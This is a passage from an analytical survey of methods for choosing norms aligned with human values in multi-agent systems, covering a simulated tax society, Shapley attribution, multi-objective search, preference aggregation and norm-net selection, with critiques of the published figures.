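| Combined value | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.66 + 0.22 = 0.88 |

Efficiency holds exactly in the first two rows but not in the last. For the combined value, the paper reports a sum of 0.88, but its printed Shapley values add up to 0.83. Rounding can explain only about half of this gap. A Shapley value of 0.05 for collection would close it, but the text also gives collection's value as zero, so the error may lie elsewhere.

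Three norms contribute about equally to fairness. The fine has no effect unless the authority detects someone, so the fine and detection share credit, much like the fine and the patrols in the invented town. Montes and Sierra point out that redistribution contributes as much as either, although it also harms honest agents.

Collection is credited with 0.50 of the 0.61 for equality, but most of the reduction in inequality comes from the payout, which gives nearly equal sums to people with very unequal wealth. Montes and Sierra concluded in 2021 that inequality instead falls mostly when the authority collects the tax, before it pays anything back. If the average member represents each group and nobody evades, the Gini index under the equality norms starts at 0.320, is still 0.315 after the first collection, and drops to 0.208 after the payout. Collection hardly changes the ratios because the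 tax rates are similar for all groups, so everyone's wealth shrinks by a similar proportion.

Redistribution's Shapley value is only 0.03 because of the baseline. "Removing" this norm means returning to equal shares of the fund, and the optimal shares were close to equal, so the value measures only the small difference between the two.

Equal shares are not the only possible baseline, either. When the authority collects nothing, the fund is empty, and the society stays the same however the rules divide it. A baseline that promises the whole fund to the richest group meets Montes and Sierra's condition just as well. For a single transition without evasion, and with collection and redistribution as the only norms, the two baselines divide the credit for equality as follows:

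| Baseline shares of the fund | Collection | Redistribution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to each group | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Everything to the richest group | -0.03 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

With the second baseline, a tax introduced before the redistribution norm takes money from everybody and gives it to the rich. The tax rules and the total are the same in both rows, but almost all the credit moves from one norm to the other. Equal shares are a more natural default, but a designer who says that collection matters most for equality should also say what each norm was compared with.

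### Norms that matter despite a zero

A norm that never changes the score, whatever other norms are in force, is a null norm, and its Shapley value is zero. A norm that helps in some combinations and does harm in others can also have a Shapley value of zero, if the effects cancel out on average.

Without tax collection there is no fund to share out and no tax to evade, so fines, which are a percentage of the evaded tax, are also zero. Removing collection from the full system therefore returns the society to the baseline, and the score for the combined value falls from 0.66 to -0.22. But collection without detection scores worse than no tax, because evaders keep their wealth, draw their share of the fund and end up richer than the honest agents. When the effect of collection is averaged over all orders of adding the norms, these losses cancel the gains.

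A designer considering dropping a norm should therefore look at the score for the remaining norms, which is one of the 16 already calculated. The Shapley value is instead a way to divide the credit among the norms.

A normative system is monotone if adding one of its norms to any combination of the others never lowers the alignment. In such a system, a norm whose average contribution is zero must be a null norm, because the changes being averaged are never negative, so they must all be zero. Montes and Sierra tested for monotonicity by adding each norm to every combination that lacked it. The rules optimised for equality are monotone, while those optimised for fairness and for the combined value are not.

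A search that starts from the baseline and optimises one norm at a time can go wrong at the first step if the system isn't monotone, because a norm may look harmful until another is in place. Montes and Sierra cannot guarantee in advance that the best system is monotone, so they recommend searching all the parameters at once, even though optimising one norm at a time would save a lot of computation.

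### What happens to the other value

Rules that strongly promote one value may damage another. Montes and Sierra call a set of values compatible to degree d under a normative system if the system's alignment with each value is at least d. The highest such d is the lowest of the alignment scores, and is reported here as the compatibility. The last row comes from a search that maximised compatibility directly.

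| Norms | Equality | Fairness | Combined value | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.34 | -0.59 | -0.22 | -0.59 |
| Optimised for equality | 0.95 | -0.28 | -0.26 | -0.28 |
| Optimised for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Optimised for the combined value | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Optimised for compatibility | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The fairness norms raise equality from 0.34 to 0.60, although the fairness grade does not measure how far apart people's wealth is. They do this by pushing many honest agents into the lower half of the original range, which narrows the distribution.

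Montes and Sierra wrote in 2021 that pursuing equality is detrimental to fairness. In 2025, Sierra wrote more cautiously that promoting fairness leads indirectly to equality, but promoting equality does not lead to fairness. Both statements rest on the equality norms' fairness score of -0.28, which means that 36% of the evaders end up in the poorest group, up from 20% at the start. Compared with the baseline, however, the equality norms improve fairness by 0.31.

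This is compatible with the plot in which most evaders became the richest agents. When nearly everybody has the same wealth, an agent can end up near the top after one successful evasion or near the bottom after one fine. The equality norms are poor at punishing evaders, but they do better than no rules. They appear to harm fairness because the zero point of the fairness scale is higher than the grade that chance alone would give.

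### A combined score that can punish improvement

To search for rules that serve both values, Montes and Sierra needed one grade for each final state. They multiply the two grades:

F = equality × fairness

The score is the product of the two grades, with a minus sign in front if both are negative, since a society that is bad in both respects would otherwise get a positive score. The paper describes this rule as demanding, which is true when both grades are positive. A society graded 0.9 and 0.2 gets only 0.18, while one graded 0.6 and 0.6 gets 0.36.

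The best rules found for this score reach 0.66, while the product of their average grades is 0.71 × 0.88 = 0.62. The two figures can differ because the average of a product is higher than the product of the averages if the paths that turn out well for equality also tend to turn out well for fairness.

The rule fails when one grade is positive and the other negative. If fairness stays at -0.28 while wealth becomes much more equal, raising the equality grade from 0.50 to 0.95, the combined score falls from -0.14 to -0.27. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the order, so as long as fairness is negative, every gain in equality above zero lowers the score. A society with an equality grade of 0 and the worst possible fairness scores 0, which is higher than the -0.09 of a society with grades of 0.9 for equality and -0.1 for fairness.

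In the published results, the equality norms score higher than the baseline, a society without rules, on both equality (0.95 against 0.34) and fairness (-0.28 against -0.59). Yet their combined score is lower (-0.26 against -0.22), so anyone who used it to choose between the two would keep the society without rules.

The defect probably did little harm to the search's final result, because both grades are positive there and raising either one raises their product. It could have slowed the search, though, because among candidates with negative fairness and positive equality, the less equal ones scored higher and were more likely to become parents of the next round.

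One way to fix this is to add 1 to each grade before multiplying, so that neither factor can be negative. The score (1 + equality) × (1 + fairness)/2 - 1 still runs from -1 to 1. With the average grades above, the baseline gets -0.73 and the equality norms get -0.30, so the equality norms correctly rank higher.

Adding the scores also avoids the problem. Montes does this in her thesis, in an example where two fishers, Alice and Bob, compete for fishing spots. By default they may fight over a spot. The alternatives give the spot to whoever arrives first, or let Alice announce a spot in advance and keep it if she goes there. Alice estimates how well each set of rules serves the values that she attributes to Bob:

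| Rules | Equality | Achievement | Power | Benevolence | Conformity | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | -0.51 | 0.09 | -0.13 | -0.02 | 0 | -0.57 | -0.51 |
| First to arrive | -0.15 | 0.19 | 0.23 | -1 | 0 | -0.73 | -1 |
| First to announce | 0 | -0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.13 | -0.87 |

Alice concludes from the sums that Bob would prefer the announcement rule. The rule scores very low on his sense of achievement, which depends on how much he catches compared with Alice, but its perfect score for benevolence makes up for that. If the three sets of rules are ranked by their lowest score instead, the default rules are best. Montes uses the sum only as an example. She notes that it treats all values as equally important, and she leaves the choice of method outside the scope of her thesis.

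### Raising the lowest score

In the tax society, the search that maximised compatibility found rules that score 0.74 for both values. The search did not require equal scores, but the result is unsurprising. As long as the designer can raise the lower score by reducing the higher one, doing so raises the minimum, until the two are equal.

In the simulated path that Montes and Sierra plot, the society splits into two narrow bands of wealth, one above 50 and one below, with all the evaders in the lower band. They admit that the improvement over the rules for the combined value is small. Compatibility rises from 0.71 to 0.74, while fairness falls from 0.88 to 0.74, and many designers would prefer the earlier rules. Because compatibility is only the lowest score, it is the same for a system with 0.74 on both values and one with 0.74 and 0.80, although the second is better. A system that maximises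 compatibility therefore need not be Pareto optimal.

The punishments in these two sets of rules are the reverse of what the fairness scores suggest:

| Norms optimised for | Detection | Fine | Evader's average payment, as a share of an honest agent's | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | 45% | 85% | 83% | 0.74 |
| Combined value | 31% | 77% | 55% | 0.88 |

The payments are for agents with the same wealth, and are slightly too high where a fine would exceed what the evader owns. The rules for the combined value set a high fine, but the authority imposes it so rarely that evasion saves 45% of the tax on average. Montes and Sierra had thought that these rules relied more on fines to punish evaders. The rules still do better on fairness because, like the fairness norms, they keep an evader in the poorest group once the authority has caught him.

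Compatibility also depends on when one takes the minimum. Montes and Sierra average each value over all the paths first, and then take the lower of the two averages. Suppose, as an invented case, that a set of rules leads with equal probability to one of two futures:

| | Equality | Fairness | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First future | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second future | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

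The minimum of the averages is 0.5, but the average of the minimums is 0. The average of the minimums can never be the larger of the two. On each path, the minimum is no higher than the grade for equality or the grade for fairness, so the average of the minimums is no higher than the average grade for either value. The same issue arose with the worst-state score for the self-driving car.

A real society will live through only one of the futures, and under these rules it is certain to lack one of the two values. A designer who wants both values in the same society should therefore take the minimum of the two values' grades in each final state and then average those minimums. This needs no new method, since the minimum can replace the product as the combined grade and never falls when either value improves.

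## Finding norms for several values at once

Combining the grades for two values by taking their product or minimum fixes, before the search begins, how far a gain in one value can make up for a loss in the other. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, by Maha Riad, Vinicius Renan de Carvalho and Fatemeh Golpayegani, instead treats each value as a separate objective and searches for a set of Pareto optimal normative systems. The designer decides on the trade-off after the search, by choosing one of these systems.

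### Ranking systems without a combined score

A genetic algorithm selects candidates by comparing them. When each candidate has several scores, often neither of two candidates is better overall because, for example, one is better for equality and the other for fairness. Multi-objective evolutionary algorithms therefore compare candidates by dominance. One normative system dominates another if it is at least as good for every value and better for at least one.

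NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm of this kind, gives rank 1 to every system that no other system dominates. It sets these aside, gives rank 2 to the systems that no other remaining system dominates, and continues until every system has a rank. Systems with lower rank numbers are more likely to become parents and to survive.

With ranks alone, the search could end with a hundred nearly identical systems. NSGA-II therefore breaks ties in favour of systems that have few close neighbours. For each value, it takes the gap between the scores of a system's two neighbours of the same rank and divides it by the full range of scores in that rank. The sum of these fractions is the system's crowding distance. Here are six invented tax systems:

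| System | Equality | Fairness | Rank | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | Always kept (end point) |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2/0.7 + 0.4/0.8 = 0.79 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6/0.7 + 0.5/0.8 = 1.48 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | Always kept (end point) |
| E | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | |
| F | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | |

If there is room for only three systems, the algorithm keeps A, C and D. Although no other system dominates B, the algorithm drops it because A and C already cover that part of the range.

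### Five values in the tax society

Riad and colleagues reuse the society of 200 taxpayers and its four norms, but draw the number of evaders at random. They also let the agents differ in what they care about. The government has one value, and so do four of the five wealth groups:

| Whose value | Name | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Equality | 1 - 2 × Gini |
| Group 1 (poorest) | Collect portion | 1 minus the group's own tax rate |
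| Group 3 | Fairness | Share of evaders in group 1, doubled, minus 1 |
| Group 4 | Gained amount | The group's gain in wealth, divided by the common fund |
| Group 5 (richest) | Wealth | The group's share of all wealth |

Group 2 represents citizens without particular values, so it has no value assigned to it. As a result, equality is the only objective that can get worse merely because the group's 40 members become poor. The values belong to the groups, so a taxpayer who rises from group 4 to group 5 changes values. The poorest group's value is unusual because it directly measures a parameter of the norms, so a norm that taxes the poorest at 0% gets the highest score even if they end up with nothing.

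One experiment used only equality and fairness, and another used all five values. Riad and colleagues compared four algorithms, running each 30 times for 500 rounds. Since each run returns a set of systems, they needed measures of how good a set is. Hypervolume is the size of the region of possible scores that the set dominates, measured from the worst scores found, so a larger number is better. IGD+ measures how far the set falls short, on average, of the best systems that all the algorithms found together, so a smaller number is better. The averages over the 30 runs were:

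| Algorithm | Hypervolume, two values | IGD+, two values | Hypervolume, five values | IGD+, five values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 0.904 | 0.056 | 0.322 | 0.109 |
| SPEA2 | 0.863 | 0.097 | 0.343 | 0.076 |
| MOEA/DD | 0.860 | 0.103 | 0.386 | 0.039 |
| MOMBI2 | 0.031 | 1.243 | 0.378 | 0.086 |

NSGA-II has the best averages for two values, though its lead over SPEA2 and MOEA/DD is not statistically significant. It has the worst averages for five values, probably because dominance becomes rarer as values are added. If scores were independent and random, a given system would dominate another with probability 1/4 for two values but only 1/32 for five. When dominance is rare, most systems share rank 1, so the ranking does little to guide the search. MOEA/DD also divides the range of possible trade-offs into many directions and searches for good systems in each, which still works when few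 systems dominate others.

### Which values conflict

For each value, Riad and colleagues report the system that scored highest on it in the five-value experiment:

| Best system for | Equality | Fairness | Wealth of group 5 | Gain of group 4 | Collect portion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 1.00 | 6.53 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Fairness | 0.76 | 7.00 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Wealth of group 5 | -0.60 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
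| Gain of group 4 | -0.49 | 2.83 | 0.86 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Collect portion | -0.23 | 6.23 | 0.65 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

The fairness scores cannot come from the published formula, which has a maximum of 1. The program must have calculated something else, so it is safest to read 7 only as the highest score found.

The clearest conflict is between equality and the wealth of the richest group, and it follows from the definitions alone. If everyone has the same wealth, the richest fifth owns exactly 0.20 of it. If the richest fifth owns everything, split equally among its members, the Gini index is 0.8 and the equality grade is -0.6. The simulated systems match these two cases almost exactly.

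The low tax on group 1, the poorest, doesn't prevent group 4 from gaining. Group 4's score of 1.05 probably means that it receives the whole fund, including its 5% growth, and pays no tax.

Riad and colleagues also report a conflict between fairness and the wealth of the richest group. The table offers little support for this, because the system that gives nearly everything to the richest scores 6.91 on fairness.

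Equality and fairness are almost compatible. In the two-value experiment, the fairest system had an equality grade of 0.99993, while the most equal system had 0.999996 but scored only 4.43 on fairness. So a system can be perfectly fair with almost no loss of equality, but searching for equality alone can produce a less fair system. Riad and colleagues attribute this to the small number of evaders. The way the two values are measured also contributes, since fairness depends on rank and equality on amounts. If everybody has 100 except the evaders, who have 99, both grades are nearly perfect. The sharper trade-off that Montes and Sierra found may therefore come partly from their search, which stopped as soon as a system passed 0.9.

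These equality grades look too high. Suppose a 100% tax leaves everyone with the same wealth, except for one evader among the 200 who isn't caught and ends up with twice as much. The grade is then 0.99. The authority can catch at most half of all attempts on average, so it is hard to see how any system with evaders could average 0.99999 over many paths.

Lucky sampling would explain it. Riad and colleagues ran their Monte Carlo sampling only after the search had finished, so the search may have scored each candidate on very few paths. With ten evaders and a detection rate of one half, the authority catches all ten in an average of one transition out of 1,024. A search with 100 candidates and 500 rounds scores about 50,000 systems, so some could get lucky scores. Systems with accurate scores rarely dominate a system with a lucky one, so the lucky system usually stays in the set.

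### What remains for the designer to decide

The search returns up to 100 systems for two values and 210 for five, so someone still has to choose one. Riad and colleagues say the choice depends on the decision-maker's priorities, and suggest adding a program that recommends a system. They themselves select the best system for each value, which shows the extremes but none of the compromises between values.

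Pareto optimality rules out very little here. The system that gives 99.9% of all wealth to the richest fifth is Pareto optimal because that group's wealth is one of the objectives. Any proposal that is best for somebody's value can qualify if that value is one of the objectives. Choosing the objectives is therefore as much a political decision as the later choice of weights.

To choose from the set, a designer can give each value a weight and take the system with the highest weighted sum. But people disagree about the weights. Sierra and colleagues left open how to combine different people's preferences, using simple averages only as an example. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) offers a family of methods that includes the average.

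### One consensus from many value systems

Suppose person i gives a value the weight xᵢ and has influence wᵢ on the result. The consensus is the number s that minimises

Uₚ = [Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ - s|ᵖ]^(1/p)

Here |xᵢ - s| is the person's disagreement with the consensus, and p ≥ 1 controls how much large disagreements count. The method is called ℓp-regression. When p is 1, the consensus is a median, and when p is 2, it is the average weighted by influence. As p grows without limit, only the largest disagreement matters and the influences drop out of the formula.

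For example, three people with equal influence give equality the weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and fairness the rest. The last column shows which of the invented systems A to F has the highest weighted sum under the consensus:

| p | Consensus weight of equality | Total disagreement | Largest disagreement | Chosen system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | D |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.43 | C |
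| 3 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.38 | B |
| ∞ | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.35 | B |

With p = 1, the two people who care mostly about fairness get a tax system close to what they want, and the third person's opinion has almost no effect. Raising p moves the consensus towards the third person. Depending on p, the same three opinions lead to three different tax systems, including B, which the crowding rule would have discarded.

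Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian. These labels can mislead, because the method measures only how far a person's opinion is from the consensus. The "worst-off" person is the one with the most unusual opinion, even if that person is rich. A high p also lets people move the consensus toward their view by exaggerating. If the third person claims a weight of 1 instead of 0.9, the consensus for p = ∞ rises from 0.55 to 0.60, while the median stays at 0.30.

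Their example uses survey data from 34 European countries on two values, religiosity and permissiveness. They take the share of a country's respondents who consider religion important as the country's preference for religiosity. This is a crude measure, since it counts everyone else as preferring permissiveness, but they intend it only as an illustration. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, give the consensus for more values of p:

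| p | Countries have equal influence | Influence follows population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

A number above 0.5 means that the consensus prefers religiosity. If influence follows population, the preference flips between p = 2 and p = 3. The result in the last row, 0.58, is the midpoint between the highest preference for religiosity, Georgia's 0.94, and the lowest, Czechia's 0.22. The views of the other 32 countries don't affect it.

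The 2024 paper also combines the value rankings of 795 residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality that was choosing an energy policy. With p = 1, cost-effectiveness and the protection of nature tied for first place, ahead of leadership, cooperation and self-determination. For values of p from 2 to 10, cost-effectiveness alone came first. With p = ∞, all five values tied at position 3, the middle of the ranking. In a large group, a few people with opposite views can produce such a tie, which gives a policymaker no guidance.

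Lera-Leri and colleagues advise policymakers to find the transition point, the value of p whose consensus is equally far from the results for p = 1 and p = ∞. It was near 3 for the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 for the European data. Policymakers can then tell whether a given p favours the p = 1 result or the p = ∞ result, but they still have to decide which to favour.

### Several agreements instead of one

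A consensus can also be a position that nobody holds. If half a population gives equality a weight of 0.1 and the other half gives it 0.9, the average is 0.5. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, let such a population form several agreements.

Each agent starts with weights for the values, ratings of how well each option serves each value, and limits on how much disagreement it will tolerate. Two agents form a link if their views lie within each other's limits. In every round, an agent moves towards the current views of the agents it is linked to and is also pulled back towards its own original view. It then drops links to agents who have moved out of range and can form new ones. The pull towards the original view weakens over time, so each connected group settles on a shared value system. The calculation needs no central computer that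 holds everyone's data.

Agents resist changes more strongly on values they care about. The loss from changing a rating is the change divided by (1 - ω), all squared, where ω is the agent's weight for the value. Moving a safety rating by one point produces a loss of (1/0.4)² = 6.25 for an agent with a weight of 0.6 for safety, and (1/0.7)² = 2.04 for one with a weight of 0.3. A group that minimises its total loss therefore gives the first agent about three times as much influence over the safety rating. This takes strong feelings into account, but again gives people a reason to exaggerate them.

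Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on 876 participants in the Dutch energy consultation. They set the limits from the distances between participants' value systems. The strictest limits produced 45 groups, one large and many with only one person. Relaxing the limits reduced the number of groups to 8, then 3, then 1. With 8 groups, one group's favourite policy, making the municipality a major energy supplier for the Netherlands, was another group's last choice.

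The European data gave 11 groups, 2 groups or 1. The two-group split put mostly Western countries in one group and mostly Eastern countries, plus Italy and Portugal, in the other. According to the paper, the more religious group rated adoption by same-sex couples and divorce more favourably. The national figures that Lera-Leri and colleagues published show the opposite, so the group labels are probably swapped.

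In both cases, the agreements fitted individuals better than the consensus for p = 1 or p = ∞. Some of this improvement is automatic, because smaller groups are easier to satisfy and a person alone in a group loses nothing. The comparison also favours the new method because it uses the squared loss which that method minimises. A comparison with the consensus for p = 2, which also minimises squared disagreement, would have been fairer.

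Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could offer different energy policies in areas where different groups predominate. That works for norms that can vary by area, but a national income tax has one set of rates for everyone, so the groups would still have to agree on a single set of weights.

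## Choosing norms from a list by stated or judged promotion

The searches for good tax rules need a simulated society, and often nobody can build one. For example, a city council may have to decide which of a few hundred proposals from residents to adopt, and no model covers parks, noise, school meals and parking at once. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) treated this as a choice from a fixed list, and considered only how the norms relate to one another and what they cost. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) added moral values. The authority states how far each norm promotes each value, and a program finds the best combination of norms.

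### Norm nets and sound systems

Each candidate norm obliges, permits or forbids a group of people to do something. Two norms are exclusive if they are incompatible, and substitutable if either can stand in for the other. One norm generalises another if it covers the same ground and more. A norm net is the list of candidates together with these relations. The example is border control at an international airport:

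| Norm | Content | Exclusive with | Substitutable for | Generalises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | Everyone may cross without further steps | n2, n3 | | |
| n2 | Everyone must register a passport | n1 | n3 | |
| n3 | Everyone must fill in a form | n1 | n2 | n4, n5 |
| n4 | Locals must fill in a form | | | |
| n5 | Visitors must fill in a form | | | |

A normative system is sound if no two of its norms are exclusive, substitutable or related by generalisation. The program also excludes any system that contains every norm that a general norm covers, since a form for locals and a form for visitors together amount to a form for everyone. Nine non-empty systems remain: each norm alone, and the pairs {n1, n4}, {n1, n5}, {n2, n4} and {n2, n5}.

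The first two pairs make little sense because they let everyone cross without further steps and also require some people to fill in a form. They count as sound because the program detects only the conflicts that someone has entered, and Serramia and colleagues marked n1 as exclusive with n2 and n3 but not with n4 and n5.

### From an ordering of values to a score

The authority supplies an ordering of the values, which may leave some pairs uncompared, and a degree between -1 and 1 for each norm and value. A rule that mourners wear dark clothes at a funeral, for instance, promotes respect. To turn the ordering into numbers, Serramia and colleagues give each value v the utility

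u(v) = ε + (sum of the utilities of the values immediately below v)

where ε is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each value to make ties unlikely. A norm's value support is the sum of its degrees, each multiplied by the utility of the value. A system's value support is the sum over its norms.

In the example, society prefers free movement to safety. The open border, n1, has a degree of 1 for free movement and -1 for safety, and the other four norms have the reverse. If every ε is 1, safety has a utility of 1 and free movement a utility of 2. The open border then scores 2 - 1 = 1, and each of the others scores 1 - 2 = -1:

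| System | Counting promotion only | Counting demotion too | Divided by the total of all five norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| {n1} | 2 | 1 | -0.33 |
| {n2}, {n3}, {n4} or {n5} | 1 | -1 | 0.33 |
| {n1, n4} or {n1, n5} | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| {n2, n4} or {n2, n5} | 2 | -2 | 0.67 |

The published solution, {n1, n4} or {n1, n5}, is correct only if one ignores demotion. With the stated degrees, the open border alone is best, whatever the random numbers are.

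The last column shows a more serious problem. To combine value support with other criteria, the program divides it by the total support of all the candidates, which here is 1 - 4 = -3. Dividing by a negative number reverses the order, so the winners are {n2, n4} and {n2, n5}, the systems that do the most harm to the value society prefers. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values, here 5, would avoid this.

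The random numbers can also decide the result. Suppose that n1 is exclusive with all four other norms, as it should be, and that only promotion counts. The open border scores ε₁ + ε₂, where ε₁ belongs to free movement and ε₂ to safety, while {n2, n4} scores 2ε₂, so the open border wins only if ε₁ is larger than ε₂. If both come from the same distribution, the open and controlled borders are equally likely to win, even though society has said which value it prefers.

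### Solving long lists

The program has a variable xᵢ for each norm, which is 1 if the system includes the norm and 0 if it does not. For every pair that cannot go together, it requires xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1. The total cost must stay within a budget b. Subject to these constraints, it maximises

w₁ × representation + w₂ × (1 - cost/b) + w₃ × value support

The weights add up to 1, and the program divides representation and value support by fixed totals to make the three terms comparable. Representation measures how much of the original list the system covers, so a general norm can count for itself and the norms beneath it. In the border example, suppose the weights are equal, the budget is 5, and a form costs 1 for locals and 2 for visitors. The cost term then breaks the published tie, and {n1, n4} scores 1/3 × 1/5, or about 0.07, higher than {n1, n5}.

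Serramia and colleagues prove that the selection problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. They show that a fast method for choosing norms would also solve the maximum independent set problem, which is known to be hard. One version of that problem is to find the largest subgroup of people in which no two quarrel. If each person is a norm and each quarrel is an exclusivity between two norms, the largest sound set of norms is also the largest subgroup without a quarrel.

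In practice, a standard solver coped well with artificial lists. The first 27,000 tests left values out. Lists were harder to solve when they had many exclusivities for each generalisation, because choosing a general norm removes everything beneath it from consideration. The size of the budget made little difference. Further tests added values to the hardest kind of list, one without any generalisations. The median times in seconds were:

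| Links between norms and values | 500 norms | 1,000 norms | 5,000 norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No values | 1.67 | 6.28 | 199.39 |
| Random links | 1.67 | 6.82 | 227.27 |
| 20% of norms support the most preferred values, the rest the least preferred | 1.67 | 6.37 | 190.91 |

Including values adds at most 14% to the solver's median time and can reduce it, because the solver can quickly discard norms that support unimportant values. But every link in these tests had a degree of 1, so the problem with demotion could not appear in them.

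The method is intended for sites such as Parlement et Citoyens, where French citizens had made 1,411 proposals in 11 consultations by November 2017. A solver could handle that many proposals in seconds, but preparing the input would take much longer. An average consultation has 128 proposals, which form about 8,000 pairs, and someone has to check each pair for conflicts and overlaps. Serramia and colleagues leave automating these checks to future work.

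### Ranking systems without utilities

Two years later, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), members of the same group, criticised the group's own utilities in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*. They argue that authorities find it hard to say how much a norm promotes a value, and that turning qualitative judgements into numbers is prone to errors and biases.

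The extended border example has seven norms. One is the open border, which now cannot be combined with any of the others. The other six promote safety. Three require showing an identity card, showing a passport and passing a security check, and the other three require a customs form from everyone, from foreigners or from locals. With every ε set to 1, the open border scores 2 under the 2018 method, while a passport, a security check and a form for everyone together score 3. Adding up utilities favours values that many norms support, so the method selects the controls even though society ranks free movement first.

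The new method asks only for a ranking of the values, with ties allowed, and a list of the values each norm promotes. It works like an Olympic medal table, where one gold medal counts for more than any number of silvers:

1. To compare two norms, look at the most important value. If only one of them promotes it, that norm ranks higher. If they are level, go on to the next value.
2. To compare two systems, count the norms of the highest rank in each. If the counts are equal, go on to the next rank.

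The first step adapts a procedure from social choice theory called lex-cel, and the second applies the same idea in the opposite direction. Seven norms form 128 systems, and longer lists form too many to rank one by one, so the program gives each norm a weight one higher than the combined weight of all lower-ranked norms. The six safety norms get a weight of 1 each and the open border gets 7. No sound system contains more than three safety norms, so the open border outweighs them by 7 to at most 3. Serramia and colleagues prove that these weights always lead to the same choice as the full ranking.

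The result no longer depends on random numbers or on how many norms support a value, but the method cannot express how strongly a norm promotes a value. If safety comes first, the two published solutions combine either an identity card or a passport with a security check and a form for everyone. But a form for foreigners only, or for locals only, also counts as one norm that promotes safety, so six systems tie for first place.

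The method also doesn't allow trade-offs between values, since a norm that slightly promotes the most important value beats any number of norms that strongly promote the second most important. Serramia and colleagues leave demotion to future work, so the method cannot represent that an open border might harm safety.

The medal table has a less obvious defect. Suppose that safety matters most and courtesy least, and that one norm promotes both while three others promote only safety. The first norm ranks above each of the others, so in the second step it also ranks above all three together. If it is incompatible with them, the program keeps it and drops three norms that promote safety, only because it also promotes courtesy. Counting the norms that promote each value, and comparing these counts in order of the values' importance, would avoid this defect by keeping the three norms.

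The method also requires that two mutually exclusive norms never promote the same value. The airport norms meet this requirement, but speed limits of 30 and 50 km/h do not, because a street can have only one of them and both promote safety compared with no limit. *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros, 2021) nevertheless presents the qualitative method alongside the quantitative one as a tool for decision makers.

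### The objection that the link is assumed

Both methods start from a table that somebody has filled in. Sierra and colleagues objected that this line of work did not define what a value is or offer a model for assessing how far a norm supports one. Montes and Sierra hold that this support has to be established from evidence about a norm's outcomes. In February 2023, Montes and three co-authors criticized earlier approaches more generally for treating values as labels on actions or states.

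In the border example, registering a passport has a degree of -1 for free movement, the lowest possible. A norm that closed the border could not score any lower, although it would restrict movement much more. The authority would not learn this from the 2018 method, because the method has no rule for what a degree should depend on.

### Judging actions instead of norms

Later in 2023, Serramia and colleagues replied with a definition that derives a norm's promotion from the action it regulates. For every value, a value judgement function gives each action two numbers between -1 and 1. α⁺ measures how praiseworthy it is to perform the action, and α⁻ how praiseworthy it is not to. The two must not have the same sign, since an action cannot be praiseworthy both to do and to omit.

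Two numbers are needed because some actions are good to do but not bad to omit. Picking up a stranger's litter is an example. The degree to which a norm promotes the value is then:

- obligation: (α⁺ - α⁻)/2
- permission: k × (α⁺ - α⁻)/2
- prohibition: -(α⁺ - α⁻)/2

The decision maker chooses k between 0 and 1. A low k favours obligations and prohibitions over permissions.

The example is a game in which agents walk along a path and come across rubbish. The values are civility and timeliness, and civility matters more. Each value gets a relevance one higher than the combined relevance of all less important ranks, so timeliness gets 1 and civility gets 2. The judgements (α⁺, α⁻) are:

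| Action | Civility | Timeliness |
|---|---|---|
| Clean up rubbish in one's way | 0.8, 0 | -0.5, 0.5 |
| Clean up all rubbish one sees | 1, 0 | -1, 1 |
| Kick rubbish out of one's way | -1, 1 | 1, -1 |

The authority can choose at most one of three norms. With k set to 1, they score as follows. The last row is an addition for comparison:

| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
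| Must clean up rubbish in one's way | 0.4 | -0.5 | 2 × 0.4 - 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Must clean up all rubbish | 0.5 | -1 | 2 × 0.5 - 1 = 0 |
| May kick rubbish aside | -1 | 1 | -2 + 1 = -1 |
| Must not kick rubbish aside | 1 | -1 | 2 - 1 = 1 |

The program chooses the duty to clean up rubbish in one's way. A ban on kicking would score more than three times as high, but it isn't on the list. The method finds the best system among the candidates but doesn't show whether the candidates are any good.

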